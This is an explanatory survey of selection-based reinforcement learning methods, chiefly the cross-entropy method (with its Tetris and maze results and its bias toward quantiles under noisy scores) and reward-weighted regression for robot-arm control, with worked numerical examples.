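# Selection-based policy improvement before language models, and what language-model self-training kept of it

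## The loop of trying, scoring, selecting and imitating

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make decisions by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being given the right answers. One family of methods works by selection. The system acts, something scores the results, and ordinary supervised training then makes the system more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. The improved system then goes through the same steps again.

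The loop has many names, and developers now use a version of it to train language models on their own correct answers. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) summarizes the shared idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed."

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) shows how simple this loop can be. The experiment began with a robot control program that had already learned from expert demonstrations. In each round, the program attempted a task 20 times. The researchers discarded the failures, added the successes to a growing dataset that included the original demonstrations, and trained the program on it for 500 steps. They ran 20 rounds, for 400 attempts in all. The success rate rose at first and then flattened out, a pattern that recurs with these methods.

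### The vocabulary

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the standard terms for a system that makes a series of choices in an environment. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the angles and velocities of a robot's arm or the pixels on a game screen. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, such as applying a torque to a motor or jumping to the left. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the *reward*, and moves to a new state.

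A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses actions. It is usually probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. Selection depends on this randomness, because a policy that always takes the same action in the same state never produces an alternative to select.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and its *return* is the total reward collected. In Santana's toy example, a rabbit on a two-by-two grid moves east and gets nothing, moves north and finds a carrot worth 10, then moves west into a hazard with a reward of −100. The return is −90. Researchers often multiply rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, because distant rewards are less certain. With a factor of 0.9, the return becomes 0 + 9 − 81 = −72. One can also count the return from a given step onward. From the carrot square, the undiscounted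 return is −100, whatever happened earlier.

Returns vary from run to run, so averages are useful. The *value* of a state is the average return a policy gets from that state onward. The *advantage* of an action in that state is the average return after taking the action, minus the state's value.

*Behavior cloning* is the imitation step. It trains a policy to predict actions from states, using recorded pairs of a state and the action taken there. The usual criterion is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. To measure this, one multiplies the probabilities the policy gives to every recorded action. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so in practice one adds up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The same policy maximizes both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses this definition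 with the sign flipped, as a loss to minimize.

In the simplest case maximum likelihood is just counting. If there is only one state, and the records show action A 25 times, B 30 times and C 45 times, the best-fitting policy has probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. A neural network that controls a robot can't count like this, because the same camera image hardly ever comes up twice. It approaches the maximum by gradient descent, in many small adjustments. (So gradients do appear in these methods. They are gradients of how well the policy predicts the recorded actions, and nobody has to differentiate the reward.)

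A well-known weakness of behavior cloning is that a small error can lead the policy into a situation absent from the demonstrations, where it has not learned what to do. *Physical AI* gives the example of a misaligned grasp. Collecting new attempts each round reduces this problem because the policy then trains on states it reaches itself, though only those from attempts that scored well.

### The update

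All of this fits in one formula. Draw samples from the current policy, give each a weight w that depends on its score, and fit the next policy by choosing the π that maximizes

Σ w(score) × log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all the sampled actions. With every weight equal to one, this is plain behavior cloning of the policy's own behavior, and with enough data it would reproduce the old policy and change nothing. Any improvement has to come from the weights.

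For a task with many steps, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each state that followed. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in the sum don't depend on the policy being fitted, so they can be ignored. The loop therefore needs no model of the environment, only a record of which runs went well.

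The simplest scheme crudely gives every action in a run the score of the whole run. *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search* (Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat, 2003) describes a path through a maze that starts badly and then heads quickly for the exit. Its late moves deserve imitation even though the whole run scores poorly. Mannor and colleagues scored each move by the reward from that point on and found that learning was much faster.

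If w can only be zero or one, the formula describes *selection*, which keeps the samples above a threshold and discards the rest. The threshold can be fixed in advance, as when a sample is kept only if the robot completed the task, or relative, as when only the best-scoring tenth of each batch is kept. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that their update is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, except that it leaves out the samples below the threshold.

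If w can take many values, the formula describes *weighting*. Every sample stays in the training set, but better ones count for more. The weight can be the return, or an exponential of the return or the advantage. *Learning to Fold (2026)*, which reports a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding contest, uses the exponential of the advantage. The team limited the advantage to between −2 and 2 and sampled each recorded moment in proportion to its weight, so training draws the best moments about 55 times as often as the worst.

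*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) points out that steep weights shrink the effective size of the data set when they leave most samples with a tiny weight. If one of ten samples has weight 55 and the other nine have weight 1, then by a common measure (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares) the ten carry about as much information as 1.4 equally weighted samples. Selection also shrinks the data set, but more openly, by throwing samples away.

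Weights also can't be negative. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a negative weight would let the fit raise its total forever by pushing a bad action's probability toward zero. The rabbit's −90 would need converting before it could be used as a weight. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the choice of conversion matters. An exponential, for instance, can change which policy counts as best by making a rare large reward outweigh a steady good result, so they allow only linear rescaling.

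### A worked example with three actions

Suppose a policy makes a single decision. It picks A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these actions succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The policy most often picks the action least likely to succeed. Its overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40.

Let it try 1,000 times. On average it picks A 500 times and succeeds in 100 of them, picks B 300 times and succeeds in 120, and picks C 200 times and succeeds in 180. Keep the 400 successes and discard the other 600 attempts. Among the successes the shares of A, B and C are 100/400, 120/400 and 180/400, so the maximum-likelihood fit is a policy with probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. That policy succeeds with probability 0.575. Further rounds work the same way:

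| Policy | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| After round 1 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.575 |
| After round 2 | 0.087 | 0.209 | 0.704 | 0.735 |
| After round 3 | 0.024 | 0.114 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

Each round multiplies an action's probability by that action's success rate and divides by the policy's average success rate. B's probability stays at 0.30 in round 1 because its success rate of 0.4 equals the average. By round 2 the average has risen to 0.575, above B's success rate, so B's probability starts to fall. The average improves by less each round as it approaches 0.9, the highest any policy can reach here.

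Štrupl and colleagues derive the same rule for weighting by return. The new probability of an action is its old probability times the expected return after that action, divided by the value of the state. If A, B and C always gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 instead of succeeding at random, weighting by reward would produce the table above, so in this case weighting by average reward is the same update as selecting among random successes.

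The choice of weights affects how fast the policy changes. If a failure keeps a weight of 1 and a success gets e, about 2.72, one round gives probabilities of roughly 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The success rate is only 0.47 because the 600 failures still keep the policy close to its previous behavior. Raising the weight of a success to about 55 gives a success rate of 0.567, nearly what selection achieves.

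The improvement in each round does not depend on these particular numbers. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) proved for an early payoff-based procedure that, under certain conditions, the average return must rise even when the parameters change a lot in one step. The argument appears later, with the mathematics the methods share.

The arithmetic assumes a very large batch. With only ten attempts in the first round, the chance of getting no successful C is about 14 percent. If some other action succeeded, the fit then gives C a probability of zero. The policy never tries C again, so later rounds can't reveal that it was the best choice. Researchers call the set of actions with more than zero probability the policy's *support*. The loop can redistribute probability within the support, but it can't add actions to it. Much of the practical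 work in these methods is keeping good actions from dropping out early.

### Policy gradients and value functions

Policy-gradient methods start from the same kind of runs. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, estimates which small change in the policy's parameters would most increase the expected return, takes one step in that direction, and collects new runs. Imitation instead trains for many steps on one batch, toward a fixed target, which is the mix of actions in the runs it kept. Russo shows that with success-or-failure scores, the first training step of imitation points in exactly the REINFORCE direction, so the loop becomes REINFORCE if fresh runs replace the old ones after every step. Methods that learn a value function, such as Q-learning, estimate how much return each action leads to and choose the action with the highest estimate. In the three-action problem, a value learner with accurate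 estimates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 would switch to C at once and succeed 90 percent of the time, while imitation is still at 83 percent after three rounds. But accurate estimates are often hard to get in a task with long runs and many states, whereas imitation needs only a score for each run.

### The four methods

Four methods made this loop known before language models took it up. The *cross-entropy method* began as a statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events and became a general optimizer. *Reward-weighted regression* comes from robotics, where random trial and error on a physical machine is slow and sometimes dangerous. *Expert iteration* belongs to board games and pairs a fast neural network with a slow search through possible continuations. *Filtered behavior cloning* applies the selection step to recorded data. (Roboticists also use that name for loops with fresh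 attempts, as in the experiment with 20 rounds.)

| Method | What is sampled | Who or what scores it | What the next policy imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Whole runs, or complete settings of a policy's parameters | The total reward of each run | The best-scoring fraction of the batch, called the *elite set* |
| Reward-weighted regression | Actions or movements, with random variation added | A reward function | Every sample, in proportion to its weight |
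| Expert iteration | Positions from games that the system plays | A tree search, which looks ahead from each position | The moves that the search prefers |
| Filtered behavior cloning | Nothing new: the runs come from an existing data set | The returns in the records | The runs with the highest returns |

Expert iteration fits the formula less closely than the others because it selects moves during the search, not whole games afterward. In each position, the search compares possible moves and picks one that is usually better than the network's own choice. The network then learns to choose the search's move without searching. Filtered behavior cloning goes through the loop only once because, with no new attempts to score, a second round could only filter the same records again.

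## The cross-entropy method: learning Tetris by keeping the best tenth

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates at random, keeps the best few, and makes the next batch resemble them. It began outside machine learning, as a way to estimate the probability of rare events. For example, a good telephone network turns callers away so rarely that a simulation of normal traffic can run for a very long time without producing a single case. In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, published an adaptive way to estimate such probabilities, and by 1999 he had turned it into a general optimization method.

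### From rare events to best solutions

Statisticians often estimate the probability of rare events with *importance sampling*. They simulate a distorted system in which the event is common, then weight each sample by its probability in the real system divided by its probability in the distorted one. A badly chosen distortion makes the estimate very noisy, and good distortions are hard to guess. Rubinstein's procedure finds a good one in stages.

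The tutorial by de Boer and colleagues illustrates the method with a network of five links between two points, A and B. The link lengths are random, with averages of 0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the task is to estimate how often the shortest route from A to B measures 2 or more, which is about 13 times in a million. The program first drew 1,000 random networks and kept the 100 whose shortest routes were longest, all at least 0.575. It changed the average link lengths to fit those 100 networks, applying the correction factors, and drew 1,000 more. As it repeated these steps, the cutoff for the top tenth rose to 1.03, then 1.50, then 1.92, and reached 2 in the fifth round. A last batch of 100,000 networks, drawn using the adjusted averages, gave the estimate in about three seconds. A direct simulation of similar precision took nearly two hours.

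The procedure also concentrated its changes on the links that matter. It raised the average length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69, but that of the third only from 0.1 to 0.13.

This climb does not depend on the target being 2. If the rare event is reaching the highest possible score, the same steps become a search for the best solution. The correction factors drop out because the starting distribution is now an arbitrary choice, with no real system to correct back to.

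### The algorithm

1. Choose a starting distribution over candidates, usually a broad one.
2. Draw N candidates from it and score each one.
3. Rank them, and set a threshold so that a fraction ρ of the batch reaches it. These candidates are the elite set.
4. Fit the distribution to the elite set by maximum likelihood.
5. Smooth the result by mixing it with the old distribution: new parameters = α × fitted parameters + (1 − α) × old parameters.
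6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the threshold has stayed the same for several rounds.

For a yes-or-no choice, the fit in step 4 again only requires counting how often each answer appears in the elite set. For a number drawn from a bell curve, the new mean and variance are those of the elite set.

The name comes from this step. In the rare-event problem there is an ideal distribution to sample from, namely the real system restricted to the cases where the event happens. Nobody can write it down without already knowing the answer, so Rubinstein looked for the nearest distribution of a convenient type. He measured nearness by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which de Boer and colleagues also call the cross-entropy. For an ideal distribution g and a candidate h it is

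D(g, h) = average of log g(x) − average of log h(x)

with both averages taken over samples x from g. Only the last part depends on h. Minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing the average log-probability that h gives to samples from g, and the elite samples stand in for those. That is the maximum-likelihood fit of step 4.

De Boer's tutorial also has a toy optimization problem that shows how quickly this can happen. The program must find a hidden string of ten bits, 1111100000, given only the number of positions each guess gets right. It starts with an even chance of a 1 in every position, makes 50 guesses per round, keeps the best tenth, and uses no smoothing.

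| Round | Threshold | Probability of a 1 in each position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 in all ten |
| 1 | 7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.4, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

After one round, the five elite guesses have permanently fixed four of the ten positions, all of which happen to be correct. A guess with seven correct bits has a 30 percent chance of being wrong at any given position, so the chance that all five elite guesses are wrong there is about 1 in 400. That risk is small here, but it grows with the number of positions and with the difficulty of telling good guesses from bad ones.

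Smoothing reduces the risk. With α = 0.7, a typical setting, an option missing from the elite set keeps 30 percent of its old probability instead of dropping to zero. But an option that starts at 0.5 and misses five elite sets in a row still falls to about 0.001. Smoothing mostly gives a good option a few more rounds in which to turn up again.

### Learning a policy by counting

Mannor and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning in 2003. Their policy was a table with one row for each state and one probability for each action. It began with equal probabilities everywhere. The program used the table to generate N runs, kept the runs with the highest return, and recomputed every entry:

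π(a | s) = (number of elite runs that took action a in state s) ÷ (number of elite runs that visited s)

This is behavior cloning on filtered runs, almost to the letter. (A run that passes through the same state twice counts once in the denominator, where ordinary behavior cloning would count both visits.)

The faster version of the algorithm scores each move only by the reward that follows it and sets a separate threshold for each state. It ranks the runs that visited a state by the reward they collected from that point on, then copies the actions of the best few percent.

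The separate thresholds are necessary because a run adds little further cost once it is next to the exit, whatever it does. With a single threshold for all squares, those near the exit would fill nearly all of the elite set, and the policy would learn little about the rest of the maze.

A small example in *Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) shows the same failure when chance picks the state. A coin toss sets x to 0 or 1, the policy sees x and chooses d as 0 or 1, and the reward is 2x + d. Choosing d = 1 every time is best and gives an average reward of 2. But the top tenth of a batch consists entirely of runs with x = 1, because even the worse choice there scores 2, while the best choice with x = 0 scores only 1. The policy therefore learns to choose d = 1 when x = 1 but keeps choosing at random when x = 0, so its average reward never rises above 1.75. Dambreville notes that ranking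 runs separately for each state would solve this but becomes impossible when there are many states.

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a maze, a 20-by-20 grid with walls and with the start and exit in opposite corners. The penalty averaged 1 for a legal move and was 50 for trying to walk into a wall. To add uncertainty, they made legal moves fail 5 percent of the time and attempts to walk into a wall succeed 5 percent of the time, which also helped the first aimless runs reach the exit. Each round had 1,000 runs and an elite fraction of 3 percent. In every experiment, the program found the target exactly within 5 to 10 rounds, in under a minute on a 500-megahertz Pentium.

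Their other test got around the large number of states by searching over the settings of a policy instead of actions. A shop owner decides every day how much stock to order, and pays for purchases, for surplus stock and for orders that can't be filled. A sensible rule is to order enough to bring the stock up to a fixed level, so each candidate is just a level. The program draws 100 levels from a distribution, tries each one in a simulated shop, and fits the next distribution to the best. Levels have to be whole numbers, so the cost has no slope for a gradient method to follow, but the cross-entropy method uses only the scores.

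When seven products shared one storeroom, the search had seven levels to set. Over ten runs, it ended on average within 0.1 percent of the best levels found by a much slower search. Each run took about 20 rounds and 650 seconds. Ordering up to a fixed level may not be the best kind of rule when products compete for space, so the 0.1 percent measures only how well the search did among rules of that kind.

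In this second form, the program copies the settings of good policies instead of the actions from good runs. It can do this even when no state comes up twice.

### Tetris

The cross-entropy method was a natural choice for Tetris. The standard board is 10 columns wide and 20 rows high, which allows roughly 2^200 arrangements of full and empty cells. Pieces of seven shapes arrive one at a time, full rows vanish, and in most research the score is the number of rows cleared. Researchers generally use a simplified version in which the program picks a column and a rotation for the current piece without seeing the next one, and the piece then drops straight down.

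A typical Tetris program considers every possible placement of the piece, describes each resulting board with numbers called *features*, and picks the placement with the highest weighted sum. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis introduced a set of 21 features in 1996: the heights of the ten columns, the nine differences in height between neighboring columns, the height of the tallest column, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a full cell somewhere above them. Learning to play then means finding 21 weights. Algorta and Şimşek (2017) recount in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that researchers who used these features with value functions, policy gradients and linear programming had reached averages of about 2,800 to 6,800 lines.

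In 2006 István Szita and András Lőrincz tried the cross-entropy method on the same 21 weights and averaged about 350,000 lines. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) describes their setup. Each weight came from its own normal distribution, which started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. In every round the program drew 100 sets of weights, played one game with each, kept the ten best sets, and adjusted the means and variances to match those ten. After each round it played 30 games with the mean weights to track progress.

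One game is a very rough test of a set of weights, because Tetris scores vary so much that even an average over 30 games has a margin of error of 37 percent either way. Many of the ten "best" sets must therefore have been lucky. When Thiery and Scherrer played more games per set, the search needed fewer rounds but didn't produce better players. With 100 new sets in every round, a set selected by luck apparently does little lasting harm.

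### Why the search stops too early

Reaching 350,000 lines required an addition to the algorithm. Without it, the bell curves narrow so fast that the search stops making progress before it finds good weights.

The arithmetic is simplest when there is a single weight and a higher weight always scores better. In a large batch drawn from a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and its standard deviation is 0.41 times the old one. The mean therefore moves by 1.75 standard deviations in the first round, by 0.41 times as much in the second, and so on. These steps add up to about three of the original standard deviations. Starting from a standard deviation of 10, as in the Tetris experiment, the mean would never get much past 30, even though a weight of 1,000 would score higher.

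With 21 weights, selection reduces the variance of each one less, but the variance also shrinks for a second reason. The variance of ten samples around their own mean is on average only nine tenths of the variance of the distribution they were drawn from. Even a weight that has no effect on the score therefore loses about 10 percent of its variance per round, and almost 90 percent over 20 rounds.

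Szita and Lőrincz countered this by adding a fixed amount, which they called noise, to every variance after each fit. In the one-weight example, adding 4 to the variance each round keeps the standard deviation above about 2.2, and the mean keeps climbing by almost 4 per round. They tried no noise, constant noise, and noise that started near 5 and fell to zero by round 50. Decreasing noise gave the 350,000 lines. But the experiments took a month of computing, and they ran each version only once.

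Thiery and Scherrer wrote a much faster simulator and ran each version ten times.

| Noise added to each variance | Average lines at the end, across ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000 |
| Constant, 4 per round | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Decreasing from 5 to 0 | 5,000 to 250,000 |

Without noise, every run leveled off after about 20 rounds, and the best did no better than the older methods. So the added variance accounts for most of the method's advantage in Tetris. The repeated runs also changed which kind of noise is preferable. Decreasing noise still produced the best single player, at 240,000 lines, which is consistent with the original result given the margins of error. But it also produced some very poor players, so constant noise is the better choice for anyone who can do only one run.

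*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a much smaller demonstration, using a policy with just two parameters. Each round generated 500 candidates and kept the best 50. Without noise, the search still collapsed onto a suboptimal policy, so a bigger batch alone is evidently not enough to prevent this. With constant noise, it reached the optimum from all three starting points.

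### Better features and the hand-tuned rival

The strongest Tetris program of the time averaged 660,000 lines without using machine learning. Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player, had chosen its six features and set their weights by trial and error. The features included holes, the height at which a piece lands, the depth of narrow wells, and the number of changes between full and empty cells along each row and column.

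Dellacherie's figure understates his program's lead over 350,000, because it comes from the original game, in which pieces need room to appear and turn at the top of the board. Thiery and Scherrer rebuilt his program and ran it in the simplified game, where it averaged 5.2 million lines. With six good features and hand-picked weights, it cleared about fifteen times as many lines as the player with 21 mediocre features and optimized weights.

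The obvious next step was to optimize the weights of the good features. Using constant noise and the same settings as before, Thiery and Scherrer got 17 million lines from Dellacherie's six features, about three times what his own weights achieved. They then added two features of their own, the number of rows that contain a hole and the number of full cells lying on top of holes. That doubled the average again, to 35 million. Putting the 21 older features back in made almost no difference, at 36 million. (These averages have a margin of 20 percent, and each set of features got only one run, because games this long take weeks to simulate.)

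To compare with the original game, they ran the eight-feature program on a board four rows shorter. This gives a lower limit on its score under the original rules, since no piece is more than four cells high. The program averaged 910,000 lines against Dellacherie's 660,000. Their team won the Tetris event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition with this approach.

Once the features were good, the optimizer raised scores about threefold, but the features themselves made a far larger difference. Other search methods did as well or better with similar features. Algorta and Şimşek report that an evolutionary algorithm also reached 35 million lines in 2009, and that a reinforcement-learning method reached 51 million in 2013, partly by training on positions from games that Thiery and Scherrer's program had played.

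Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, also used the cross-entropy method to learn rules for playing Pac-Man. The learned rules scored higher than a hand-written set and came close to the scores of average human players.

### When luck decides who is in the top tenth

Keeping the top tenth selects the best candidates if each candidate always gets the same score, but if scores are partly luck, it favors candidates that occasionally score very high over candidates that score better on average.

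Suppose action A always scores 10, and action B scores 40 one time in five and otherwise 0. B averages 8, so A is better. A policy that picks each half the time averages 9. In a typical batch of 100, it picks each action 50 times, and ten of the B picks score 40. Those ten are the top tenth, so the policy fitted to them always picks B, and the average score falls from 9 to 8. Without smoothing or noise, the policy can't recover, because it now gives A zero probability.

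*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that the method does this in general when scores are noisy. It maximizes a *quantile* of the score, not the average. Here the quantile is the score that a candidate reaches or beats in a fraction ρ of its attempts. With ρ = 0.1, B's quantile is 40 and A's is 10, so the method favors B. With ρ = 0.5, B's quantile is 0 and A's is still 10, so it favors A. In the same batch of 100, the top half would contain the ten forties and 40 of the tens, so the next policy would pick A 80 percent of the time and average 9.6. The elite fraction therefore determines what the program learns to do, as well as affecting how fast it learns.

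An earlier paper, *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011), explains why by analyzing evolutionary algorithms that keep the top fraction ρ of a very large population. In each round, a candidate's share of the population is multiplied by its chance of beating the current threshold and divided by ρ, so the share grows if that chance is greater than ρ. As such candidates spread, the threshold rises until every candidate but one beats it less than a fraction ρ of the time. From then on, the shares of all the others shrink toward zero. The proof assumes smoothly varying scores and no mutation, but simulations with populations of a few hundred to a few thousand behaved much as it predicts.

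The test case was a dice game called Die4. A player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the results, and may stop at any time, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Stopping at a total of 17 or 18 gives the best average score, and stopping at 11 gives the best median. A player who cares only about the score reached in the luckiest tenth of games should stop at 42. The simulation settled on cautious players when it kept the top half of the population, but on players who usually lose everything when it kept only the top tenth.

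One remedy is to try each candidate many times and rank the averages, but this can take a lot of computation. Even with a hundred attempts per average, about ten percent of B's averages would still beat A's steady 10. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman instead proposed *Proportional CE*, which optimizes the mean. It replaces the cutoff with weights proportional to the scores, the same idea as the reward weighting used in robotics. Each of B's rare forties then gets four times the weight of one of A's tens, but B's zeros get no weight, so A gets more weight in total. After one round, A has a probability of 10/18, or 0.56, and the average score has risen from 9 to 9.11.

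This makes learning slower. Even with perfect averages, A needs 14 rounds to pass 95 percent, and with a batch of 100 it may not reach that level. If B happens to win 13 times instead of 10, its total reward exceeds A's and the update goes the wrong way. At the start, this happens in almost one batch in five.

Selecting by a quantile instead of the average matters in practice when some candidates take bigger risks than others, as in Die4. It may not matter in Tetris. Thiery and Scherrer model Tetris scores with a geometric distribution, which has a single parameter. If that is right, a player with a higher average also has a higher 90th percentile. This may be part of the reason one game per candidate was enough. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) derives a version for language models that keeps the bias toward risk but bounds it.

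Researchers later applied the method to planning, where the candidates are sequences of actions. A controller with a model of its surroundings can draw many sequences, simulate them, refit the sampling distribution to the best, and carry out the first action before starting again. In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, Amos and Yarats built a version for continuous control that lets gradients pass through the search, so other parts of the system can learn from how well the chosen actions turn out.

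## Reward-weighted regression: teaching motor skills to robot arms

The Tetris program could play 100 games in a round and discard 90. A robot arm can't practice so freely, because every trial takes real time and wears out the hardware, and an erratic change of policy can damage it. The arm's actions are also continuous, such as the torque at each joint, so its policy can't be a table with one probability per action.

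Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, judged most existing methods unsuitable for a robot that has to learn while running. Gradient methods were too slow, and random search could propose movements unsafe to try on a physical arm. They wanted an update that made large but smooth improvements, and built it on Dayan and Hinton's 1997 procedure.

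### Treating reward as a probability

Dayan and Hinton's idea is easiest to follow for a single decision with positive rewards. If policy π takes action a with probability π(a) and receives reward r(a), its average reward is J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a). We can treat r(a) as the probability that action a leads to "success". (Rewards above 1 are fine, because only their ratios will matter.) J(π) is then the probability of success. Improving the policy becomes a statistical problem. We observe a success but not the action that led to it, and we want to find the policy that makes this observation most probable.

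Statisticians handle missing information of this kind with *expectation-maximization*, or EM, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current policy to work out how likely each action is to have led to the success:

q(a) = π(a) r(a) ÷ J(π)

The maximization step fits a new policy π′ to these probabilities by maximum likelihood, which means maximizing Σ q(a) log π′(a). In practice, this is imitation weighted by reward.

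To see why the average reward can't fall, write the new average in terms of the old one:

J(π′) = J(π) × Σ q(a) × π′(a)/π(a)

The sum is an average over q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

log J(π′) ≥ log J(π) + Σ q(a) log [π′(a)/π(a)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the new policy's performance that can be computed using only data from the old policy. The last sum is zero when π′ = π. Since the maximization step can always keep the old policy, the maximum of that sum is at least zero. The method also has no step size to tune, which is a practical advantage over policy gradients.

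In the earlier problem with actions A, B and C, the starting success rate was 0.40 and q was 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The last sum comes to 0.19, so the new success rate must be at least 0.40 × e^0.19, or 0.48. The actual rate was 0.575. This guarantee assumes exact averages, so a small batch of lucky or unlucky trials can still make the policy worse.

### From imitation to line fitting

Peters and Schaal applied this to a policy that computes a preferred command from the state and adds random noise. The preferred command is θᵀφ(s), a weighted sum of features φ(s) of the state, and the noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For such a policy, the log-probability of an action a is a constant minus (a − θᵀφ(s))²/2σ². Maximizing the weighted log-probability therefore means minimizing

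Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − θᵀφ(sᵢ))²

This is *weighted least squares*, the ordinary way of fitting a line through points when some points count more than others. It has an exact solution, which a computer can find in one step:

θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Here the rows of Φ are the features of the recorded states, Y holds the recorded actions, and W is a diagonal matrix of weights. The new σ² is the weighted average of the squared distances between the recorded actions and the fitted line. The robot therefore explores less once its well-rewarded actions lie close together.

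### The offset and the temperature

If there is only one state, the fit is the average of the actions, weighted by reward. Suppose a robot tries actions 1, 2 and 3 and gets rewards of 1, 1 and 8. The new mean is (1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 8 × 3) ÷ 10 = 2.7. Adding 10 to every reward shouldn't change the result, since action 3 is still better than the others by 7, but it changes the weights to 11, 11 and 18 and lowers the new mean to 2.175, barely above the plain average of 2.

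Subtracting 2 from the original rewards is worse. The weights become −1, −1 and 6. The mean is then 3.75, beyond any action the robot has tried, and the variance is −1.8, which is impossible. So the rewards have to be positive, but adding a large constant to them slows learning.

The proof by Štrupl and colleagues gives the size of the slowdown. For a single decision with exact averages, one update raises the average reward by the variance of the actions' expected rewards divided by their mean. In the problem with A, B and C, this is 0.07 ÷ 0.40 = 0.175, which matches the rise from 0.40 to 0.575. Adding 1 to each reward leaves the variance at 0.07 but raises the mean to 1.40, so the gain shrinks to 0.05.

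Sometimes no offset works. If the reward is minus the motor effort and effort has no upper limit, no constant makes every reward positive. The usual solution is to use exp(r/T) as the weight, where T is a *temperature*. This is always positive, and an offset has no effect because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. But the temperature now needs choosing:

| Temperature | Weight of action 3, if actions 1 and 2 each have weight 1 | New mean |
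|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1,097 | 3.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the policy copies a single sample and its standard deviation falls from 0.82 to 0.07, so it almost stops exploring. The right temperature also depends on the units of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10.

Peters and Schaal worked with costs instead of rewards and, after each round, set the temperature to the weighted average cost of the batch. As the robot improves and costs fall, the temperature falls too, so small differences between good actions still affect their weights. In a test problem with one state variable and one action variable, adapting the temperature made learning about four times as fast.

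They also required the transformation to leave the best solution unchanged, and believed that any strictly increasing function satisfying a few conditions would do so. The earlier warning from Štrupl and colleagues about exponentials rests on a counterexample with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.67. Replacing each reward r with the exponential 3^r gives the first action 3 and the second an average of (1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 3 = 3.67, so the learner favors the worse action. This can't happen in a single decision if each action always earns the same reward, but physical trials usually involve some chance.

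### Learning to move the hand

Peters and Schaal first used the method for *operational-space control*, which means finding motor commands that give the robot's hand a desired acceleration. This is needed because most tasks are described by where the hand should go, while the motors turn the joints. If the arm has more joints than the task requires, infinitely many commands will work. A formula gives the one that takes the least effort, but it needs an accurate model of the arm. Lightweight arms full of cables and hydraulic hoses are hard to model, and *Learning to Control in Operational Space* (Peters and Schaal, 2008) shows that even a small error in the estimated masses can make the joints unstable.

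The researchers had the arm move and recorded each command along with the hand acceleration it produced. Every record was a correct example of how to produce that acceleration, so there were no failures to discard. Plain regression would still go wrong, because it averages examples, and the average of two correct commands from very different postures can push the hand in the wrong direction. The researchers therefore fitted a separate linear controller to each small region of joint positions and velocities, where averaging is safe. But controllers in neighboring regions could still learn incompatible solutions. Reward weighting solved this by giving low-effort commands more weight, which pulled all the controllers toward the same kind of solution.

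The experiments began with "motor babbling". In the 2008 version, a simulated arm moved between 60 random postures under a deliberately badly tuned controller, which produced varied data. The learned controller then took over, with noise added to its motor commands for exploration. A simulated three-joint arm learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of training, using commands almost identical to the formula's. A simulated seven-joint arm traced it nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. Training the seven-joint arm took six hours in the 2007 paper and one hour in 2008, with a setup optimized for that arm.

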